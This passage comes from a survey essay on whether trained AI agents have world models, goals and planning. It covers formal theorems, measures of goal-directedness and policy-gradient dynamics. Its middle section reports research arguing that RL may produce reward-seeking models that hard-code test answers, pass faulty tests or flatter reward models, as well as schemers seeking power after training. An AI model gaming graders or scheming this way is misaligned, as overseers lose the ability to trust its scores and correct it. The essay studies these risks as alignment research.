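Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as goal depth increased, at roughly the rate the theorem gives. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. On this view, model-free training could still produce a general agent, but the network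 would have to learn a model in the process.

### Random choices, hidden states and patchy knowledge

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. The method requires this limit because an agent that chose between the two goals by coin toss would always have at least half the best chance of success, even though its choices would reveal nothing.

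Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work for agents without randomness. The robot could choose between three successes in a row, which has a 34 percent chance, and a single failure, which has a 30 percent chance. It should choose the three successes, but it should prefer a single failure to four successes in a row, which has only a 24 percent chance. Those two choices are enough to place the probability of success between about 0.68 and 0.72.

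The more surprising extension covers agents that see only part of their environment. The theorem holds even if every situation looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the attempts. The only decision that matters is the first one, between the two goals, and to make it correctly the agent has to know the odds but not its location.

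The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true situation, so the agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, and everything looked the same to it, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities, and nobody could recover them from the policy. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The extension is sound, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of goals.

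Uniform competence is also a demanding assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent without memory or randomness will fall below any fixed standard once the goals are deep enough. For example, an agent that does 99 percent as well as possible at each of 300 steps may do only 5 percent as well as possible overall. The 2025 theorem still holds because it fixes the depth in advance, but no such agent can meet the theorem's standard at every depth.

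Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. An agent that does well on goals that depend on a transition makes choices that imply an accurate estimate of it. If the agent does badly, its behaviour fits more than one model, and it may have a wrong model or plan poorly with a good one. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door at places where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper at places where it had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

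The researchers built into these agents the model they planned with, so the experiment checks whether the test works, not whether training by reward creates world models. It does show how an agent can appear to plan well on one task and rely on bad habits on the next.

### A world model is not a planner

An enormous table could list the best action for every goal and every history up to some length. An experimenter could look up the robot's choices in the table, note where the listed action switches, and recover the transition probabilities. The table would satisfy the theorem, even though choosing an action from it requires only a lookup. Whoever filled it in may have planned, just as the bottle cap's designer searched for a good shape. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

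A real network couldn't hold such a table for long goals, so it would have to compress the information. The argument about compactness then applies again, and so does Vendrov's reply to it. The theorem doesn't help to decide between them, because it applies equally to a network that searches, one that steers by formula and one that has stored its answers.

The theorem does not cover agents with a single goal. If the icy robot only ever has to reach the far end of a corridor, "always go forward" is the best policy whether its attempts succeed 70 percent or 10 percent of the time, so the policy gives no information about the ice. Richens and colleagues similarly prove that when an agent's goals all concern the very next step, even perfect behaviour gives no information about the transition probabilities.

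The CoastRunners boat had one scoring rule and took no goal as an input. The same is true of a chess network trained only to win. Either network might still contain a world model, and might even plan with it, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this. A language model that follows instructions is closer to the theorem's agent because it takes goals as input. But its environment is neither finite nor unchanging, and its competence varies so much between tasks that any guarantee would cover at most some of what it does.

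## The view that trained models come to aim at reward

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from its training text about tests, graders and what tends to earn a good mark. Developers then train it on many kinds of task, each scored in some way. The argument for reward-seeking is that such a model will increasingly act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It might value reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so this claim is broader than the one Turner rejects.

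A model can seek reward without cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could hard-code the answers to some tests but writes the program properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. Another model might write the same program without thinking about the grader. The two models would behave differently only when the first believes that no grader is watching or that the grader is easy to fool.

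### A motive that works everywhere

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat a model's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when it leads to actions that earn reward. Some patterns count as motivations, because they favour actions that the model believes will bring about a certain result. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" only to predict behaviour, and do not claim that a network has a separate part for each one.

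Their example is a coding model whose reward combines the number of tests it passes with a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the work. If one test in ten is wrong, a model that aims only to write correct code will fail those tests, while a model that aims at reward will pass them and will also write in whatever way the reward model tends to rate highly. Training therefore favours aiming at reward over the aim the developers intended.

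Other motives could earn just as much reward, so a model's reward alone doesn't show which motive it has. The model might be what Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, combining, for example, a habit of passing every test, even incorrect ones, with a habit of writing in the style that the reward model prefers. Or it might be a schemer, which earns reward because it wants something that depends on its influence after training, such as power to pursue a long-term goal.

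Training on varied tasks might lead a model to aim at reward. When no learned habit fits a new kind of task, the model may still be able to work out what the grader will reward. If that reasoning leads to a good score, training strengthens it, and the model can use it again on other unfamiliar tasks. A habit that suits only one task is strengthened only by that task. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with how language models learn from text. Each passage strengthens both the model's memory of that passage and the general rules that help predict it, but the general rules are strengthened more overall because they help with so many passages.

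### How much variety would it take?

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this argument into a small mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on rules specific to that task. If p is the probability that it reasons about reward, S its average reward when it does so, and L its average reward when it relies on local rules, the expected reward is:

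p S + (1 − p) L

A step of policy-gradient training then raises the log-odds of reward-seeking, log(p / (1 − p)), in proportion to:

p (1 − p) (S − L)

The factor p is there because training can strengthen only what the model tries. Practice also improves S and L, each according to how often the model uses the corresponding approach. While p is tiny, the local rules get nearly all the practice and catch up, so reward-seeking has to take over before its advantage disappears.

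Here is an example with invented numbers and one environment, meaning one kind of task with its own scoring. Suppose that p starts at 1 in 1,000, that reasoning about reward earns 0.9, and that local rules earn 0.4. The gap is 0.5, and practice with the local rules shrinks it by 1 percent each round. Each round raises the log-odds by 0.1 times the expression above. While reward-seeking is rare, this lowers the 1,000 in "1 in 1,000" by about 0.1 times the gap, or 0.05 in the first round. Over a long run the gaps add up to 0.5/0.01 = 50, so the total fall is about 5. Reward-seeking ends at about 1 in 995, so the model still uses the local rules almost every time.

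Now suppose the model trains on many environments at once, and that a tendency to reason about reward carries over fully between them while local rules do not carry over at all. Every environment then adds to the same tendency, so with N environments the total fall is about 5N, but the local rules improve no faster than before. With 100 environments, the model ends up reasoning about reward in about 1 in 500 attempts, and with 150, in about 1 in 250. Reward-seeking overtakes the local rules at just over 200 environments. With 220, the model reasons about reward in about 99 percent of its attempts.

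If reward-seeking starts ten times rarer, at 1 in 10,000, the change comes at about 2,000 environments. This relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *Physics of RL* found a roughly straight boundary in its simulations, including some where the environments had different starting conditions and varied in how closely they resembled one another.

In this example, each added environment also adds training, but variety can affect whether reward-seeking takes over even when total training is fixed. Suppose there is enough computation for 40,000 rounds across all environments. With 100 environments, each gets 400 rounds, which is enough for the local rules to close nearly all of the gap, and reward-seeking stays at about 1 in 500. With 400 environments, each gets only 100 rounds, so more than a third of the gap remains when training stops, and reward-seeking has taken over.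 Variety favours reward-seeking because it gives the model less practice at each task, so its local rules stay poor for longer.

Real training may not follow such simple arithmetic, so researchers have begun to measure the pressures directly. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers verified it empirically across different training pipelines and models. In early measurements of reward-seeking itself, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase it, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

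### Close relatives of reward-seeking

The same reasoning makes some related aims plausible. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses that term for models that aim at influence over how the model will behave in use, or at something that closely leads to such influence, such as reward. Each of these is a single aim that applies to every task. A schemer must also check whether earning reward still serves its distant goal. If it always does during training, the check has no effect on behaviour and may disappear, which would leave a model that simply pursues reward.

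The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for the whole current episode. Redwood Research also considers a model that chooses each action only to maximise that action's return, the discounted sum of later rewards that policy gradients use. The two models behave identically if there is one reward at the end and no discounting, but they can differ when rewards arrive at several times. With a discount factor of 0.9, 10 points that arrive ten steps later count for about 3.5, so the model that maximises each action's return would take 4 points now, while the model that wants the largest total for the episode would wait for the 10. Redwood Research suggests that models that maximise each action's return might be less likely to seize power, since it would be nearly impossible to do so in a single action.

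A model might also want to keep its influence after training, and give up reward when the two conflict. Developers could try to distinguish such a model from one that wants immediate reward with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the model full control over its own training inside an isolated container. A model that wants immediate reward would set its reward to the maximum, even if it expected the developers to scrap it afterwards, while one that wants lasting influence would behave well.

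The test works only if the model believes the offer. Training against bad results could teach a reward-seeker to distrust the test, or replace it with a model that seeks influence and is harder to catch. Redwood Research describes these as idealised cases and expects the motives of real models to be blurrier. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly describes the misbehaviour of current models as increasingly like fitness-seeking, but still somewhat incoherent.

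### Does variety favour reward in particular?

One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across many tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Following instructions works across many tasks too. If graders always reward exactly what the instructions ask for, a model that follows instructions will do as well as one that seeks reward, even on new tasks. Training on varied tasks then gives reward-seeking no advantage over following instructions, which is the motive developers want.

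Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where graders reward something other than what the instructions ask for, as when a test is wrong or a reward model gives flattery high scores. Such flaws are common, and Mallen and Shlegeris expect them to become harder to avoid as tasks get harder. They suggest that developers either improve the graders or change the instructions during training to match what the graders reward, so that a model can earn the reward while still following instructions.

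The number of different kinds of grader also matters. Mallen and Shlegeris think it quite possible that developers will use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case a model could get by with one motive for each. A thousand programming tasks that all use the same sort of test might then count for little more than one environment in the arithmetic above, because the relevant number is how many different incentives the model faces.

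### Starting probabilities and motives that tie

If two motives earn the same reward, their starting probabilities can decide which one wins. Geodesic, an alignment research group, showed this with a toy model in which training changes the score behind each option's probability by an amount proportional to:

probability of the option × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose options A and B both earn 1 and option C earns nothing, and the model starts by choosing A 20 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 70 percent. The average reward is 0.3, so A's score rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and B's by only 0.07. A pulls further ahead of B although it earns no more. Geodesic proved that, with very small steps and exact averages, the ratio between the probabilities of two such options keeps growing. Real training estimates the averages from a limited number of attempts, so even two options that start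 equally likely can end up with very different probabilities because of early luck.

Geodesic then replaced the options with motives. A model acting on one motive usually completes the task both in training and elsewhere, while a model acting on the other completes it just as often in training but usually fails elsewhere. Whichever motive is more common at the start comes to dominate. The success rate during training looks the same in either case, so a developer couldn't tell from the training scores which motive dominated.

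The starting point matters less when strategies earn different rewards. In another of Geodesic's examples, a model can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly, while a cheat always works. Suppose the model starts out trying honestly half the time, cheating 1 percent of the time and otherwise failing. The average reward is 0.41, and the update for the honest approach is about 33 times as large as the one for cheating, mainly because the model tries it far more often, so training teaches the honest approach first. But once the model is honest 99 percent of the time and cheats 1 percent, the average reward is 0.802. The honest approach, which earns 0.8 on average, is now slightly below that, so training begins to favour the cheat.

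In Geodesic's toy model, the option that earns the most reward always wins given exact averages and enough training, so a good starting point only delays the cheat. Real training may stop long before then. Mallen and Shlegeris say many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some cheats that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. They expect habits learned from text to keep shaping a model's behaviour, though less so as reinforcement learning increases. Geodesic's model also has only one task, so it cannot show whether a variety of tasks would produce reward-seeking from a starting point that makes it unlikely. Geodesic warns that none of its toy models proves anything about language models.

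### Do motives compete so cleanly?

*Physics of RL* lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two categories, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and assumes that skill at a task doesn't improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward. But in a programming task, a model that works out what the grader rewards still has to write the program, and it presumably uses the same programming skill as a model that never thinks about the grader.

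Correcting this assumption could strengthen or weaken the case for reward-seeking. If better programming also improves the attempts that involve reasoning about reward, reward-seeking keeps its advantage for longer and, as the essay notes, would win more easily. But if reasoning about the grader adds nothing once the model can write good programs, reward-seeking has no advantage at that point. The model would then be putting effort into reasoning that earns no extra reward, which the toy model does not penalise.

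It is also hard to predict which motive training will reinforce when it rewards an action. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) gives the example of developers who remove general information about graders from a model's training text to discourage it from chasing scores. Training might still reward the model for following automated graders' criteria to the letter. Without a clear concept of a grader to tie this habit to, the model might start taking people's requests literally too, where it previously paid more attention to what they meant. Puria presents this as a possible outcome, not the most likely one, but it shows how an attempt to prevent reward-seeking could spread it.

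*Physics of RL* proposes testing its model on purpose-built language models. Researchers would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, and train a model to reason this way at a chosen starting rate. They could then train copies on different numbers of tasks and see whether reward-seeking can develop from a lower starting rate when there are more tasks. This would test the central prediction much more directly than looking for the effect in a large commercial training run, where researchers can't vary one factor at a time.

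### Networks with no concept of reward

The argument hardly applies to the boat in the lagoon. Meinke cites the boat as a system that gets reward in an unintended way without seeking it, because the network has no concept of a reward model. In the formula from *Physics of RL*, the push towards reward-seeking is proportional to p. If a network never reasons about reward, p is zero, so the push stays at zero however many environments the network trains on. Before the push could begin, the network would have to form some representation of reward that could guide its actions, and the toy model does not cover how that might happen.

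A small network that receives its reward as an input, like the lever-pulling networks of Wang and colleagues, can learn to respond to it. But a network that sees only a maze or a game board has much less information about its reward. Varied training might still teach it a general skill, such as searching for routes, because that would help on every level. Experiments on small networks can therefore test whether training by reward produces planning, or goals that carry over to new surroundings. But the failure of small networks to seek reward is very weak evidence about language models, which start reward training with a concept of reward that the small networks lack.

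## The view that "goal-directed" is a description, and the measures built on it

Explanations based on habits, internal search or reward-seeking all make claims about what training leaves inside a network. Another approach treats "the boat wants points" purely as a way to predict what the boat will do, and judges it by how accurate the predictions are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this approach for people, animals and machines in *True Believers* (1981). On his account, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does, and there is nothing more to having them.

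### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways to predict behaviour. From the physical stance, an observer uses a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes a thing will do what its designers built it to do. People expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing chess against a computer can use this stance to rule out most of the computer's legal moves, because only a few would help it win.

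One worry about the intentional stance is that it fits everything. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to match, so the description adds no predictive power. With people, animals and chess computers, by contrast, the stance often gives predictions that nobody could practically get any other way.

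Dennett argues that observers are free to treat a system as having goals or not, but that how well this stance works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every particle in a stockbroker's body and so have no need to mention beliefs or desires. They would foresee the exact finger movements and sounds with which the broker orders some shares. But if they had no concept of an order, they would miss that countless other movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market.

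Dennett also argues that rich predictions about a system's behaviour limit what can be inside it. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment. A device that notices shivering people, works out the local climate and shops around for fuel would be harder to reuse for another task, because its internal organisation would have to fit its surroundings closely. The theorem of Richens and colleagues similarly connects broad competence to an internal model.

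### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. A device description states directly how a system responds to its inputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less competently. If the two kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

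M_agent is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed actions, and M_device is the same for the device descriptions.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device description was a table of reactions that gave a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. In each agent description, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of mistakes. The researchers supplied the moves themselves, so the triangle had no inner workings to discover.

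The odds were over 200 million to one in favour of "device" when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 940 to one in favour of "agent" when it went straight to a balloon. The odds for "agent" rose to nearly 100,000 to one when it took a roundabout route of 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple table of reactions would explain the route. A path that followed the walls was classified as a device.

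The circling result depends on which goals the researchers allowed, so it doesn't settle the case of the boat in the lagoon. All four agent descriptions were about balloons. None had a goal such as staying near the walls or passing the same spot repeatedly, so those paths could hardly have been classified as an agent's. If the list for the boat included "knock over as many targets as possible", the method might well classify its circling as an agent's. The method also cannot reject both options. It classified a hundred random moves as 92 percent likely to come from a device, although neither kind of description fitted them well.

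A system can count as an agent on this approach without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues' example is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without the hand-written search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot of its behaviour.

### Measuring goal-directedness in nats

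*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how goal-directed a policy is instead of classifying it as goal-directed or not. Given a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, MEG measures how much better one can predict the policy's actions by assuming that it is trying to get high utility than by assuming that it acts at random.

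This requires a prediction of how something with that goal would behave at each level of competence. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves a given average utility, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single decision, the probability of action a in situation s is:

π_β(a | s) = exp(β U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β U(a′, s))

The sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β stands for competence. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. With n possible actions, the score is:

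MEG = max_β E[log π_β(a | s)] − log(1/n)

E is the average over the situations the policy meets and the actions it takes. The first term measures how well the best-fitting β predicts those actions, and the second measures how well random guessing predicts them. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

A mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. Random guessing gives each move a probability of one half, which is a log probability of −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting β also gives that move a probability of 80 percent. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. The score is the improvement over random guessing, 0.19 nats. A mouse that goes towards the cheese half the time scores 0, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

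The score measures the average evidence per decision that the mouse is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random. Over 20 decisions, 0.19 nats per decision adds up to about 3.9 nats, so 16 moves towards the cheese and 4 away are about 47 times as likely under the best-fitting goal-directed policy as under random movement.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is no more likely to be an accident than always running towards it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative score. Multiplying every utility by the same amount doesn't change the score, and a goal that the mouse cannot influence always scores 0.

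They also tried the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. Policies with more random moves scored lower. When the researchers widened the target from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. But when they used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did.

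This is a problem for anyone using such scores to find out whether a network is after reward. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect a result only through an intermediate step, a policy scores at least as high for that step as for the result, when each is scored with its best-fitting utility function. If the boat's steering changed its points only through the targets it hit, its score for hitting targets would be at least as high as its score for earning points. The measure therefore could not show that the boat was after the points and hit the targets only to get them.

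### Same behaviour, same score

Suppose one mouse has a table with two entries, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right". A second mouse imagines each move, predicts whether it leads to cheese, and picks the better one. Both always get the cheese, so both score 0.69 nats. The comparison between agents and devices can't distinguish them either, because it also uses only behaviour. These measures can show that a goal predicts what a network does, but not whether the network weighs consequences or follows rules that training reinforced.

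Dennett's followers could reply that the two mice want the cheese equally, and for predicting them in this grid, that seems right. But if someone blocks the direct route, the planning mouse may find a way round while the table has no suitable entry, so the two could score differently on the blocked grid. That is a reason to test networks in new surroundings, as researchers have done by checking whether maze agents show coherent preferences there. The original score can't reveal this difference, a limit that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. They add that even two almost identical policies can score very differently if an early choice sends them to different parts of the environment.

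The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly those actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards producing the text it produces would therefore tell us little. If the researcher leaves out the outcome that a system actually pursues, the score can be misleadingly low.

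### Is there anything objective to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), the philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it, not a property of the system alone.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are technical. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. If both moves lead into a black hole, a mouse that wants to reach it also looks the same as one that moves at random. These cases are not a serious problem for MEG. It gives 0 whenever the available actions all lead to equal utility, which is reasonable as long as nobody takes 0 as proof that the mouse has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say problems of this kind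 would be easy to fix.

Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The same movements could mean that the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They may also leave open whether it would want cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Experimenters can rule out some of these descriptions by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, but they can always invent more descriptions that fit.

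The measures are harder to compute when there are other agents. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To predict what the first mouse will do, an observer needs to model what it thinks about the second, which may depend on what the second thinks about the first. The calculations soon become impractical. This limits where anyone can use the measures, but there may still be a fact about what the mice want.

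Rajcic and Søgaard also don't think that looking inside a system will settle the matter. Two systems can pursue the same goal with different internal machinery, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow may represent only the colour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw parameters. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because many different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour, and researchers usually look for goals in activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs.

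One of their targets, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), had used activations. Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model Llama 2 with feedback on either every token of an answer (a token is a word or part of a word) or just one. They treated the sparser feedback as an analogue of training that favours far-sighted behaviour. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations, and could still do so when the researchers trained the copies on different mathematics problems. But this shows only that the two kinds of training leave different traces, and the differences the classifier detected may have nothing to do with goals.

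Abel, Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). To decide whether something is an agent, an observer has to choose where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and what changes in behaviour count as adapting. They argue that each choice is arbitrary and can change the answer. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees". A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is equally good.

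These arguments refute the idea of a single, context-free amount of goal-directedness, but they don't show that a measurement is useless once someone has stated the goal and the setting. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we can still measure it. Dennett's test also helps to choose between descriptions. Attributing a goal to the thermostat predicts nothing that "it is stuck at 20 degrees" does not. Where two descriptions predict equally well, Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about which is right. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

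### Doing as well as it can

A stated goal also makes it possible to separate effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the abilities and resources it has to achieve a given goal. Their score is:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

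Suppose a mouse's nose points it to the correct side 80 percent of the time, and the mouse always follows its nose. Its MEG is only 0.19 nats, but its GD is 1 because it does as well as it can.

The researchers gave language models tasks with simulated blocks. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, and could measure each block any number of times with an inaccurate ruler. They first tested how accurately the model estimated heights when that was its only task, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as accurately while building them. If random choice gives 15 centimetres, full use of the model's ability gives 18, and the model achieves 17, it scores two thirds.

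Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Newer models may well do better. More important for the dispute over objectivity, a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its plain performance, so its score on one task gave some indication of how fully it would use its abilities on another. This supports the claim that a measure relative to a stated goal can predict behaviour. However, the main tasks all involved similar blocks, so the result is weaker evidence about how the models would behave elsewhere.

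### Behaviour and internal maps in a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal representations. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, received a text map of a maze and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The mazes ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in density from open floors to layouts with a single route between any two points.

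The model made fewer optimal moves as the mazes grew larger and denser. It did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, which suggests it wasn't relying on a preference for particular directions. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The model was also drawn to the key when the key was useless. When there was no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its few wrong moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The goal in the prompt still predicts most of what the model did, but this simple association may explain some of the exceptions.

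The researchers tested whether the model's wrong moves came from an inaccurate internal map of the maze. They used probes, simple models trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. One probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it located walls poorly. The researchers then worked out the best move on each map the probe decoded. About 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, so the model may have been moving sensibly toward the goal's position in its internal map.

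That figure needs some caution, since it was 88 percent in fairly open mazes, where several moves are often equally good, and 37 percent in the densest. If the best move were picked at random from the four directions, it would match a given wrong move 25 percent of the time. Overall, about 87 percent of the model's moves fitted the real maze, while 82.5 percent fitted the decoded one. The probe therefore missed some of the information the model used, and some of the apparent mistakes in the model's map may have been the probe's errors.

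Another set of probes predicted future moves from the model's activations. A probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5 percent afterwards. Longer sequences, however, were easier to predict before the reasoning, when a probe got the next five moves exactly right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. A larger probe did not do consistently better, which makes it less likely that the probes were solving the mazes themselves. The activations therefore contained information about future moves, but this counts as a plan here only if it also influences what the model does now.

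In a first attempt to test whether the maps influence the model's moves, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a maze where the start or the goal was somewhere else. This affected the model's choice only when they changed every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the model gave its move. Changing a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had read the maps had no effect. The model might store the same information in many places, so that changing one isn't enough, or the maps might be by-products that play no part in choosing a move. These possibilities are easier to tell apart in small networks trained on games, which researchers have studied with both probes and interventions.

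## Does training find the best-rewarded strategy or the nearest one?

Training by reward makes many small changes to a network, each of which raises the expected reward, at least on average. Any habits, internal search or aim that training produces must develop through these changes. They always lead to the best policy in some problems, but in others they stop at a worse one or would take impractically long to reach the best. Theorists can predict fairly precisely what happens in small problems. Larger networks sometimes fail in the same ways, and sometimes in ways the theory doesn't cover.

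### One change at a time

The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which training should move a policy's parameters θ:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

J(θ) is the policy's expected return from its usual starting situations. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. E averages over the situations the policy visits, giving later visits less weight, and over the actions it takes there. Dividing by 1 − γ turns the average into a total for the whole run. In practice, training software estimates this from individual runs, using the return that followed each action.

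Q includes all the later rewards, so the gradient in the theorem reflects an action's long-term consequences. But Q measures the effect of changing one action at a time while the agent otherwise behaves as before. If a better strategy requires several changes together, the gradient can point away from it.

*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) illustrates this with an example from *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019). An agent is in either a left or a right state, and at each step it goes left or right. Staying left costs 1, switching sides costs 2, and staying right costs nothing. The aim is to minimise the total cost, with a discount factor of 0.8. The agent starts on the left 60 percent of the time. Its policy is a single number θ, the probability of going right, which is the same in both states.

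An agent that always goes left gets a total penalty of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 if it starts on the left. If it starts on the right, the penalty is 2 for switching plus 0.8 × 5, which makes 6. Its average penalty is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. An agent that always goes right gets a penalty of 2 if it starts on the left and none if it starts on the right, so its average penalty is 1.2.

Now suppose that training starts with the agent that always goes left. If this agent goes right once from the left state, it incurs a cost of 2 to get there, 2 to come back, and 1 at every later step. The discounted total is 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, compared with 5 for staying put. Going right once from the right state lowers the cost from 6 to 4.8, but the agent is rarely there. Its discounted visits are 4.6 to the left state and 0.4 to the right, so the slope of the cost is 4.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 7.8. Any small increase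 in θ therefore raises the cost, and training leaves the agent always going left.

For this problem the whole curve is easy to work out:

J(θ) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ²

The cost rises to about 6.7 at θ = 0.325 and then falls to 1.2 at θ = 1. An agent that starts by going right 30 percent of the time learns to always go left, while one that starts at 35 percent learns to always go right. An agent that starts at 50 percent is also past the peak, so it learns the better strategy of always going right. The task and the reward are the same in each case, and only the starting point affects the result.

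The squared term explains why following the gradient doesn't lead to the better policy. Going right earns more reward only if the agent does it several times in a row. If the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of going right at each step, it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of going right at two particular steps. As θ approaches zero, such runs stop contributing to the gradient, which is why DeWeese and Qu call it "myopic".

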